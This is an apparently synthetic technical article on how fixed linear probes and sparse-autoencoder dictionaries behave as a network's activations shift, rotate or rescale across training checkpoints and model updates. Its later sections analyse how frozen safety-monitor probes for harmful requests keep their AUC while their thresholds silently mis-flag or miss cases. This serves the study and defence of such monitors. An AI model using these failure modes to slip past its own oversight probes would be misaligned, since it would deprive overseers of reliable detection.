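# Fixed probes and dictionaries as measures of how representations change during training

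## Reading a network's representations while the network is still changing

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights many thousands of times, and during training it comes to represent things it did not represent at the start, such as whether a noun is plural or a request is harmful. Researchers study these representations with tools that they fit to the numbers inside the network. Most of these tools come from work on finished networks, and their results are harder to interpret while the representations are still changing. When a tool that suits the final network gives a different result on an earlier version, the earlier version may have lacked the information, or it may have held it in a form that the tool does not detect.

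### Checkpoints and activations

Researchers follow training through checkpoints, which are saved copies of a network's weights. Pythia, a family of open language models that the research group EleutherAI published for such studies, has checkpoints from the random initial weights to the final step, 143,000. At any checkpoint, one can feed the network a text and record its activations, the vector of numbers it computes at a given layer and position. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, researchers usually record them from the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of all the layers so far, which every layer takes as input and adds to. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) worked with vectors of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers.

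An activation hardly moves from one training step to the next. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved a bound on this movement in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. If the size of the gradient never exceeds $G$, and a change of size $\delta$ in the weights changes the activation by at most $L\delta$, then a learning rate below $\epsilon/(LG)$ keeps the movement in one step below $\epsilon$. Xu and colleagues concede that these assumptions are idealised. The bound also covers only a single step, but most neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, and small movements can add up to a very different vector by then.

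### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Here, a reader is any tool that a researcher fits to activations in order to interpret them. The simplest is the linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a labelled property from an activation $x$. A few hundred labelled examples are often enough to fit one. Its score is $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation and $b$ is an offset. This score equals the signed distance of $x$ from the probe's decision boundary, multiplied by the length of $w$. It depends only on the component of $x$ along $w$, so moving $x$ any distance at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score.

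The usual summary of a probe's performance is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and 0.5 is chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold, but it also does not show when an old threshold no longer works well.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. In the standard form, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out, the encoder and the decoder are

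$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent. A latent's row in $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and its bias determine when it fires and how strongly, and its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ under some rule that keeps most latents at zero. The older rule adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|$ to the error. A newer one, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the rest to zero. Latents differ from features, which are properties that the network itself represents. A latent may capture all of a feature, part of it, or none of it.

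Two numbers describe how well a dictionary fits. Explained variance is the share of the variance of the activations that the reconstruction accounts for:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The dictionary in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), which has 8,192 latents with 32 active at a time, left a fraction of 0.032 unexplained, so its explained variance was 96.8%. That is a good fit, though the same work found that reconstruction quality gave no hint as to which of its dictionaries would be useful for steering the network. Note also that the denominator comes from the checkpoint under study. If the activations spread out during training, explained variance rises even though the absolute error has stayed the same.

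The other number is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. With a ReLU encoder, L0 can rise or fall when the activations change. Under a strict TopK rule, it cannot exceed $k$, so a poor fit has to show up as lower explained variance.

### What a changed reading can mean

Every reading, be it an AUC, an explained variance or the mean activation of one latent, depends on the reader as well as on the activations. A neat illustration comes from a reader that is part of the network. The unembedding matrix, or readout, turns a language model's last activation into a score, called a logit, for each token of the vocabulary. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, gave Pythia-1B the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000. With the readout of that checkpoint the model preferred "is". When they applied the final checkpoint's readout to the very same activation,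 the correct "are" came out ahead. For an activation $h$ and a token whose row in the readout is $w$, they write the change in the logit $\ell$ between two checkpoints as

$$\Delta \ell = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w.$$

A frozen reader is fitted at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to the others, so $\Delta w = 0$. Only the term $\Delta h \cdot w$ remains, so any change in the score must come from the activations. But different changes in the activations can produce the same change in the score. The scores of plural and singular nouns move closer together if the network has stopped distinguishing the two, but also if it still distinguishes them just as sharply along a different direction.

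A second reader can pull these cases apart. Write $m(r, X)$ for the reading that reader $r$ gives on activations $X$, with $r_0$ for the reader from a reference checkpoint and $r_t$ for one that the researcher has refitted to checkpoint $t$. Then

$$m(r_0,X_t) - m(r_0,X_0) = \big[m(r_t,X_t) - m(r_0,X_0)\big] + \big[m(r_0,X_t) - m(r_t,X_t)\big].$$

The left side is the change measured with a frozen reader. On the right, the first bracketed expression compares the checkpoints using a reader fitted to each. The remaining expression is the mismatch, the part of the measured change that disappears when the reader is refitted.

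Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) faced this ambiguity with dictionaries in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, which studies successive generations of models, each trained on text written by the previous one. If the original SAE did worse on a later generation than on a matched control, the dictionary might have been stale because the activations had shifted away from those it was trained on, or the geometry of the representation might have changed. So they made every measurement twice, once with the original SAE and once with a copy fine-tuned on the generation being measured.

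The identity above is exact, but interpreting it correctly requires a well-fitted $r_t$. If the refitted reader has had too little training, $m(r_t,X_t)$ is too low, which makes the mismatch look smaller than it is and the loss of information look larger. Two readers fitted to the same checkpoint with different random seeds will also disagree slightly, and differences smaller than this noise floor are not worth discussing. A frozen probe's AUC can stay flat even when the network reorganises substantially, because the probe's score ignores movement at right angles to $w$.

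### Why researchers freeze a reader anyway

With one dictionary for all checkpoints, latent number 512 has the same decoder direction at step 1,000 as at step 143,000, so a plot of its activity over training at least follows a single direction. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a method on this property in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They define the drift of latent $f$ as the change in its mean activation between the first checkpoint and the last, which is meaningful only if $f$ refers to the same direction throughout. They train their dictionary on activations pooled from all the checkpoints before freezing it, which avoids some of the problems of a dictionary trained on a single checkpoint.

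Separately trained dictionaries offer no such index. The order of the latents is arbitrary, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) points out, so two runs may learn the same latents but number them differently. To follow a latent, a researcher must match latents across the two dictionaries by the similarity of their directions or of the inputs on which they fire. This matching introduces errors, because SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn partly different directions. This is the reason He and colleagues give for avoiding separate dictionaries altogether.

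Freezing a dictionary or probe also saves work. To interpret a latent, a person or a language model has to look through the inputs that make it fire and write a label. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents and a series of 32 checkpoints, training a new dictionary at every checkpoint would require more than half a million labels, while a frozen one would require 16,384. Freezing a probe saves less. Tsatsos lists the steps in retraining one for a new model: collecting labelled prompts again, extracting the new activations and fitting again. Most studies of training use labels that belong to a fixed set of texts, so retraining doesn't require collecting them again.

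Sometimes a probe is frozen simply because it is already in use. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes safety monitors, which are probes that flag harmful requests or private data inside a deployed model. These probes stay the same while engineers fine-tune or compress the model. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), a fair comparison requires a frozen SAE. The small SAE, with 256 latents, is trained only on the base model's activations so that no fine-tuning data can leak into it, and the same encoder then runs at every fine-tuning checkpoint.

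Fixing the probe or dictionary keeps each direction constant, but the network may not keep using that direction for the same feature. In the Pythia models that Xu and colleagues followed through pretraining, feature directions kept drifting after the features had acquired a recognisable meaning, and settled only late in training. A label that fits latent 512 at the end of training may therefore be wrong for the same latent near the beginning.

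### Location, recoverability and use

Between two checkpoints, a network may change which directions in activation space encode a piece of information, whether a newly fitted linear probe can recover it, or whether later layers use it. Each of these can change while the others stay the same, but readings from frozen probes and dictionaries don't separate them.

Information can change location in a representation and still be recoverable. A new probe can adjust to such a change of coordinates, but a fixed one cannot. *RST* (2026), which studies variational autoencoders (networks that compress data into a short code and rebuild it), gives an exact construction in which the information stays perfectly decodable but reading it through a previously fixed interface fails. Location is also more than a single quantity. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out that a model could in principle keep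 the axis for one task in place while reorganising everything else, or turn that axis and leave the rest alone. In the models it compares before and after a round of reinforcement learning, the task axis and the representation as a whole moved together, mostly in the middle and late layers.

A network can also contain information that a probe can recover but the network does not use. He et al. call information available once a linear probe can decode it from the last activation, and natively expressed once the model's own readout prefers the right answer. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, subject number became available before the readout of the same checkpoint, or of any other intermediate checkpoint, expressed it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained models to keep chosen content decodable and found that the content could be easy to read from a layer even when patching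 the activation there (swapping in another value) barely changed the model's behaviour. A successful probe is therefore evidence that a model stores information, but showing that the model uses it requires interventions or the model's own outputs.

A rotation separates location from the other two cleanly. Suppose that between two checkpoints every activation $x$ at some layer turns into $Rx$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix, so that $R^\top R = I$. Suppose also that the next layer, which used to multiply its input by a matrix $M$, now multiplies it by $MR^\top$. The result is

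$$MR^\top R\,x = Mx,$$

the same as before, and nothing downstream is any different. A new probe with weights $Rw$ gives $(Rw)\cdot(Rx) = w\cdot x$ on every input, hence the same AUC. Gupte and colleagues use this identity to show that a probe on all the latents of a linear dictionary survives a rotation of those latents. The frozen probe computes something else:

$$w \cdot (Rx) = (R^\top w)\cdot x.$$

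If training multiplies the activations by a matrix $R$, a fixed probe with direction $w$ gives the new activations the same scores that a probe along $R^\top w$ would give the old ones. That direction was not fitted to the labels, so depending on $R$, the AUC may barely change or may fall to chance.

Trained networks allow a partial check of the idea. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) transfers the classifier head of one network into the coordinates of another using a rotation and an affine correction, both estimated from the two networks' activations on shared inputs. Within the directions those inputs span, the head's function is preserved to about one part in a million. The condition is harder to meet in a language model, because all later layers take their input from the same residual stream and would all have to change to match the rotation.

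The frozen probe's drop in the rotated network reflects a real change, because the activations moved and their movement caused the mismatch. Describing a drop as "only mismatch" is fair if it means that a new probe could still recover the information, but wrong if it means that the network stayed the same. Mismatch and real change can therefore both explain the same drop, and a drop can include both a part that refitting the probe removes and a part that remains because the information has become harder to recover.

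A researcher can keep the reader frozen, which preserves its directions and labels, but its readings then mix mismatch and loss. Refitting the reader at every checkpoint removes much of the mismatch, but the latents must then be matched across checkpoints. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) takes this approach, training a new SAE for each checkpoint and layer. An alignment map, a linear or affine transformation that carries one checkpoint's activations into another's coordinates, lets the old reader run on the new network. Duan fitted such maps without labels. Joint fitting trains one dictionary on several checkpoints at once, either on pooled activations or as a crosscoder, in which each latent has a separate decoder direction for every checkpoint.

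## What moving activations do to a frozen linear probe

When an activation moves by $\Delta x$, the score of a frozen linear probe changes by $w \cdot \Delta x$. The effect on the probe's performance depends on the direction of the movement, whether all inputs move together, and which metric is used. Some movements make the error rates at a fixed threshold much worse without changing the AUC.

### A worked example

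Take two classes of input whose activations form round clouds of equal size, and scale $w$ to length one. Along $w$, the positive class has its mean at $+1$ and the negative class at $-1$. The standard deviation is 0.5 in every direction and the threshold is 0, so the means lie four standard deviations apart. If both clouds are Gaussian, this distance, written $d'$, determines the AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

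$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the AUC depends on the difference between two random scores, which has $\sqrt{2}$ times the spread of either one. With $d'=4$, the AUC is 0.998, and the probe detects 98% of the positives and wrongly flags 2% of the negatives.

Suppose further training shifts every activation by $-1$ along $w$. The positives now centre on the threshold, so the detection rate falls from 98% to 50%, while false positives almost vanish. The AUC doesn't change because the scores keep the same order. Moving the threshold to $-1$ restores both original rates.

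Rotating both clouds by an angle $\theta$ about the midpoint between them, in a plane that contains $w$, moves their means to $\pm\cos\theta$ along $w$. The clouds are round, so their width along $w$ stays the same and $d'$ shrinks to $4\cos\theta$. The AUC barely falls over the first 30 degrees, because the cosine changes slowly near zero and an AUC near 1 is not very sensitive to $d'$. It is 0.92 at 60 degrees and 0.5 at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees the classes swap order along $w$, so an AUC far below 0.5 means that they are still well separated, with the sign flipped.

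In a real network the midpoint is rarely at the origin, so rotating the whole activation space about the origin also shifts the midpoint. Even a small rotation can make the threshold inaccurate while barely changing the ranking. If the midpoint is ten units from the origin, at right angles to $w$, a rotation of 5.7 degrees in the plane spanned by the midpoint and $w$ can move it one unit along $w$. This halves the detection rate, as before, while the AUC stays at 0.998.

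Multiplying every activation by the same positive number doesn't change the probe's classifications if the threshold is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe detects 84% of the positives, and doubling all activations raises this to 93%. If the spread doubles while the means stay the same, the AUC falls to 0.92, the same as after the 60-degree rotation. A new probe would restore the AUC to 0.998 in the rotated network, but no linear probe could do so in the network with the doubled spread. Rescaling each coordinate by a different factor is closer to a rotation, since the frozen probe again behaves like one that points in a different direction. This matters in practice because researchers usually standardise each coordinate before fitting a probe, and a frozen probe keeps the old means and standard deviations.

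Finally, movement at right angles to $w$ leaves every score as it was, even if it differs from input to input.

| Movement | AUC | Positives detected | Negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any movement perpendicular to $w$ | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| Shift of $-1$ along $w$ | 0.998 | 50% | under 0.01% |
| Rotation of 30° about the midpoint | 0.993 | 96% | 4% |
| Rotation of 60° about the midpoint | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
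| Rotation of 90° about the midpoint | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Spread doubled, means unchanged | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |

### Rotation in trained models

Tsatsos measured the rotation and the performance of frozen probes on the same prompts. The study started from four base models without chat training: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has a successor that its developer tuned to follow instructions and a distilled successor that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

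The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words, such as a safe question about killing a Python process and an unsafe one about killing a person. The probe was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, fitted to activations from one layer of the base model. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt excluded from the fitting data, and standardised a successor model's activations using the base model's statistics.

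Tsatsos measured the rotation as the angle between the models' safety directions, each running from a model's mean activation on safe prompts to its mean activation on unsafe ones. Distillation had turned this direction by 30 to 35 degrees and instruction tuning by 17 to 34. The probes had AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models. These changed by between -0.011 and +0.010 on the distilled models, and by between -0.006 and +0.027 on the instruction-tuned ones. On a second set of prompts, from the benchmark OR-Bench, the changes were between -0.015 and +0.053. The size of the angle did not predict the change in AUC. The changes are small, but they don't rule out a loss, since the intervals on the distilled models reach down to -0.045 and are, as Tsatsos notes, too narrow.

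The worked example suggests that a 30-degree change should weaken a frozen probe only slightly, and the probes did even better than it predicts. If the clouds were round and only the angle had changed, a frozen probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the $d'$ that a probe fitted to the successor achieves. For the distilled models that share is 0.82 to 0.86, but the frozen probes kept 0.88 to 0.98. In the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a new probe reached an AUC of 0.881 and the frozen one reached 0.875, while the cosine implies about 0.83.

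One reason could be that real clouds are not round. Go back to the worked example and suppose that the inputs vary a lot along $w$ (standard deviation 0.5) but little along a perpendicular direction $u$ (0.1). A rotation by 30 degrees in the plane of $w$ and $u$ pulls the means together along $w$ by the factor $\cos\theta$. It also turns the long side of each cloud away from $w$, and the spread of the scores becomes

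$$\sqrt{0.5^2\cos^2\theta + 0.1^2\sin^2\theta} \approx 0.44.$$

The spread shrinks by almost the same proportion as the distance between the means, so the probe keeps 99% of its $d'$ instead of 87%. Tsatsos illustrates the result with a sketch of this kind of rotation, partly into a direction along which the prompts barely vary.

A second reason is that a fitted $w$ need not point along the safety direction, because logistic regression also accounts for how the activations vary within each class. The safety direction can then rotate around $w$, at a constant angle to it, without bringing the class means closer together in the scores. Tsatsos finds the pattern consistent with part of the rotation being at right angles to $w$, but calls this finding exploratory. It rests on four values, and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent excess over the cosine.

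To test whether a turn of 30 degrees is specific to safety, Tsatsos used the same method to build 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three used whether a prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. Distillation rotated the controls by comparable amounts. The safety direction turned slightly more than all 35 splits in three of the model families and slightly less in the fourth, and the direction for length turned further than the safety direction in every family. The controls suggest that distillation moved the activations generally. A study that measured only the safety direction might have concluded that the effect was particular to the representation of harm.

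Sampling error also contributes to the angle between two estimated directions. Varshney argues in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) that two estimates of the same direction agree only up to a limit that depends on the sample size and the geometry, and that one cannot interpret a cosine without knowing that limit. Tsatsos corrected for this noise by repeatedly splitting the prompts in half, which changed the cosines by no more than 0.03, too little to explain the rotation.

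Rotations of this size seem to happen during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the first stage after the base model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the training stages of the open OLMo models. The cosine between the base model's direction and those of the later stages was 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. Among the later stages it was at least 0.998, so a probe frozen after supervised fine-tuning would have stayed closely aligned with the later directions.

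### Error rates at a fixed threshold

Translation of the activations breaks a probe in use but does not change its AUC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted probes for harmful prompts and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with its successor, leaving the probes and thresholds unchanged. In their main results, which cover 18 comparisons on 16 public updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

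The share of benign prompts flagged rose most between the base version of Mistral-7B and its first instruction-tuned version, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC went from 0.917 to 0.911. Detection of harmful prompts also rose, from 40% to 79%, as one would expect if most scores had moved up together. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model, the detection rate instead fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUC slipped only from 0.978 to 0.973, so someone monitoring the AUC would have missed both changes.

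A threshold that flags 1% of negatives is far out in the tail of their scores, so small shifts in the scores have a large effect on the false-positive rate. In the worked example, that threshold is 0.16. If all scores rise by 0.5 (one standard deviation), the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 9%, while the AUC stays at 0.998. If instead the standard deviation of the negatives grows by a quarter and their mean doesn't change, the false-positive rate rises to 3%.

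Shire and Kim tested whether these two changes, in the mean and in the spread, account for what they observed. Write $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ for the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ for the values after it. Their model moves every old score $s$ to

$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. Over 63 combinations of update and layer, the change in the false-positive rate that this predicts was within a factor of 1.5 of the observed one in 90% of cases. With the shift alone the figure was 73%. The advantage is clearer in the 22 cases where the rate really moved: 17 correct with both terms, nine with the shift only. Because the model takes $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ from the updated network, it explains the change after the fact and does not forecast it.

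How much accuracy a new threshold can recover also depends on whether the loss came from a translation or a weaker signal. Shire and Kim report that Varshney, using constructed scores, found that refitting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a translation but only a minority of that lost to a weaker signal.

In the same experiments, only a small part of each movement affected the probe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. After 25 steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean activation on benign prompts had moved by 51 units, with each coordinate measured in its own standard deviations. After 25 steps on the general instructions of the Alpaca dataset, it had moved by 29. Both movements were nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, with cosines of 0.041 and -0.001. The average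 absolute cosine for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is 0.012. The movement along the probe's direction, found by multiplying length by cosine, was about 2.1 units towards the harmful side for the safety data and less than 0.04 units the other way for the general data. At the frozen threshold, detection of harmful prompts rose by 27 points with the safety data and 4 with the general data. Each figure comes from a single training run, but only movement along a linear probe's direction changes its score, so the total size of a movement is a poor guide to its effect on the probe.

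Measures of overall similarity have the same weakness. Linear CKA compares two networks' activations on the same inputs and gives 1 when they differ only by rotation and uniform scaling. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B it was at least 0.99 at every layer, yet the probe's false-positive rate at the frozen threshold tripled.

It is less certain how often this happens. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first group of nine comparisons, nearly all from a base model to an instruction-tuned one. The second group was mostly updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, and only three of its nine moved far. But Shire and Kim used plain prompts for the first group and chat-formatted prompts for nearly all of the second, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. Tsatsos's probes give some independent support. At the same threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's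 benign but harmful-sounding prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones, though their ranking had barely changed.

### Probes carried forward through pretraining

All these comparisons start from finished models. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) applies probes from earlier pretraining checkpoints to later ones, using OLMo 3 and Apertus, another open model. For each prompt from six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the researchers sampled several answers and recorded the share that were correct. The probes had to predict this share from the model's activations on the prompt, before it had written anything.

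The type of probe made a large difference. The best was a small transformer that takes in the activations of all the layers in turn, which Liu and colleagues call a submodel probe. When they trained one at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B, its AUC was 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the end of pretraining. A submodel probe trained at step 1,400,000 reached 0.778 on the same final checkpoint, so training the probe about a million steps earlier lowered its final AUC by less than 0.03. Their other design attached LoRA corrections to the model's own weights and trained those to produce the forecast. Its AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same period. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the corrections becoming obsolete as the weights they were learned for change. A submodel probe works on activations, which they think change more smoothly.

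A plain linear probe averaged only 0.581 on the checkpoint it was trained on, and Liu and colleagues report no results for it on later checkpoints. Their study therefore shows that some frozen readers keep working through pretraining, but not that linear ones do. The labels also depend on the checkpoint, unlike the harmfulness labels in the earlier examples, because each AUC measures the forecasts against the problems the current checkpoint can solve. Liu and colleagues conclude that the mapping from activations to success is an invariant property of the architecture. That seems too strong, because a probe that had only learned to recognise hard questions would also keep its AUC, provided the same questions stay hard throughout.

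Here too, the probes' rankings degraded less than their numerical forecasts. On Apertus, the AUC of a submodel probe from step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 at the final checkpoint, while its mean squared error grew from 0.080 to 0.138. A probe trained on the final checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the growth came from the mismatch between the older probe and the final checkpoint. The rest reflects success becoming harder to forecast in absolute terms. The gap was wider when Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an OLMo 3 checkpoint. The model's actual average score dropped from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's forecast dropped only from 0.52 to 0.46, while its AUC was still 0.76.

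### What one may infer from a stable or an unstable score

If a frozen probe separates the classes with an AUC of 0.9 at another checkpoint, a linear probe can do at least that well on the activations there, however much the network has otherwise reorganised. A stable AUC therefore rules out the loss of the property on those inputs, up to sampling error.

A frozen probe's score can stay flat even when the activations have changed, including along $w$. Tsatsos's frozen probe scored 0.027 higher on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B than on the base model. A probe fitted to the instruction-tuned model scored 0.052 higher than the base score, so a real gain outweighed a loss of 0.025 from the frozen probe's mismatch. If the gain had been only 0.025, the frozen score would have been flat. A flat score can also mean that the activations moved too little to test the probe. In a preliminary run,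 Tsatsos applied the probes to checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning and found AUC changes of at most 0.002, but the activations in those models had a cosine of 0.9998 with the originals.

Failing to detect a trend also does not show that a quantity stayed constant. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point about an OLMo 3 model. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 59% to 51%, while probes refitted during training showed no trend.

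If the AUC falls, the classes are less separated along $w$ relative to the spread of the scores. The frozen probe cannot show whether the difference between the classes has rotated away from $w$, the activations within each class have spread out, or the network has stopped distinguishing the classes. If the AUC holds but the error rates change, the probe still ranks examples as well as before, but the scores have shifted or stretched. The probe then needs a new threshold before one can claim that the network's capacity has changed.

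Both inferences require the same inputs at both checkpoints, because new data can change a score even when the network hasn't changed. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) froze both a video-language model and a probe that judges whether the model has had enough footage to answer a question. On test sets with a different share of positive cases, the probe still ranked the videos better than chance, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.76, but the old threshold was badly off. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 93% of the accuracy gap between the old threshold and the best possible one. Tsatsos found a similar problem within the base models, where a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

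During pretraining, a frozen probe's low score on an early checkpoint is especially hard to interpret, because early activations carry less of the information the probe detects. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new probes for the truth of statements at each checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, and their error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining. A probe fitted at the end of that stage and then frozen would do worse on the early checkpoint even if the direction for truth had never moved. If the direction had also moved, the score would be even lower, and one could not tell from it how much of the drop came from each cause.

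## Telling information that moved from information that was lost

When a frozen probe's score drops, two tests help to tell whether the property moved or was lost. The researcher can train a new probe on the new checkpoint, or keep the old probe and map the new activations back into the old coordinates before scoring them.

### Training a new probe

The first test repeats the original procedure on the new checkpoint, with the same labelled inputs and the same kind of probe. Suppose the old probe had an AUC of 0.95 on its own checkpoint and has 0.80 on the new one, where a new probe reaches 0.92. The old probe has lost 0.15, and refitting recovers 0.12 of that, or 80%. In general, the recovered share is

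$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{new probe}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{frozen}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{base}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{frozen}}}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the mismatch as a share of the whole drop. It exceeds 1 if the network now represents the property more clearly than before. It is unreliable for small drops. If the AUC fell by 0.01 and the new probe's AUC is uncertain by 0.01 either way, $\rho$ could be anything from 0 to 2.

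If a new probe succeeds on held-out inputs, the property is linearly readable from the representation. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have dropped the property or encoded it in a way that only a nonlinear probe can decode, or the researcher may have had too few labels to train the probe.

### Mapping the new activations back

The second test needs no labels. The researcher runs the same inputs through both checkpoints, which gives pairs of activations, $x_i$ from the old network and $y_i$ from the new one. The researcher then subtracts each network's mean activation and looks for a single matrix that maps every $y_i$ close to the matching $x_i$.

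If the matrix may only rotate or reflect, this is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\ \sum_i \|x_i - Qy_i\|^2, \qquad \sum_i x_i y_i^\top = USV^\top, \qquad Q = UV^\top.$$

The middle expression is a singular value decomposition, in which $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with no negative entries. Because $Q$ doesn't change the length of any vector, minimising the distances means maximising $\sum_i x_i \cdot Qy_i$. This sum equals the trace of $U^\top QVS$, which is largest when $U^\top QV$ is the identity.

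Dropping the restriction on the matrix gives the affine least-squares map. Its matrix is

$$A = \Big(\sum_i x_i y_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i y_i y_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small penalty on large entries. Both maps remove a shift, because the researcher subtracts the new mean and adds the old one back. The Procrustes map also removes a rotation, and the affine map can undo any invertible linear change, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others. The table gives the outcome for each kind of change, assuming plenty of data.

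| Change between checkpoints | Old probe alone | Old probe after a Procrustes map | Old probe after an affine map | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | AUC holds, threshold is off | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Rotation | Usually loses AUC | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Unequal stretching | Usually loses AUC | Recovers in part | Recovers | Recovers |
| Property present but not linearly readable | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
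| Property erased | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Applying an old probe $w$ after an alignment map $A$ is equivalent to using a linear probe on the new checkpoint's activations $y$, because $w\cdot(Ay) = (A^\top w)\cdot y$. If the old probe works, the property is linearly readable in the new checkpoint. If it fails, a new probe trained on labels may still succeed, because training can search all directions for the best one.

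For the affine map one can go further. Substituting the formula for $A$ gives

$$A^\top w = \Big(\sum_i y_i y_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i y_i\,(w\cdot x_i),$$

which is the ordinary regression of the old probe's scores on the new activations. The procedure is "label-free" in that nobody has to label anything, but it amounts to training a new probe with the old probe's scores as targets. The two tests are therefore less independent than they look. The regression also shrinks the scores towards their mean wherever the new activations predict the old ones imperfectly, so an affine map can restore the AUC and still leave the old threshold in the wrong place. A Procrustes map allows much less adjustment of this kind, which makes its success stronger evidence that the old geometry has survived.

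Neuroscientists met the same problem with brain-computer interfaces, in which a decoder turns the activity of recorded neurons into the movement of a cursor or robotic arm. Electrodes shift and neurons drop out of the recording, so a decoder fitted one day can fail soon after. In *Stabilization of a brain–computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces of neural activity* (2020), Degenhart and colleagues summarised each day's recordings as a few patterns of shared activity. They got the old decoder working again by aligning these patterns with earlier ones, without knowing where the monkeys meant to move the cursor. The same year, Gallego and colleagues reported in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* that decoding from aligned activity worked for up to two years, while decoders fixed to the raw recordings deteriorated. The problem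 is easier in artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit and give both checkpoints exactly the same input.

### Fine-tuning and quantization

Duan ran both tests on updated versions of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using linear probes for four properties: harmful requests, private data, high-stakes situations, and the contrast between unsafe and safe requests in XSTest. The probes used activations from six layers at the last token of the prompt. For each combination, Duan trained five probes on different subsamples of the data.

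Duan then applied the frozen probes after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores weights (and sometimes activations) with fewer bits so that a model needs fewer resources to run. The other seven involved fine-tuning with small LoRA corrections, which were kept separate, merged into the weights, or trained on top of a quantized model (QLoRA). Duan planned 2,880 cells, each consisting of one probe under one update, but three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520.

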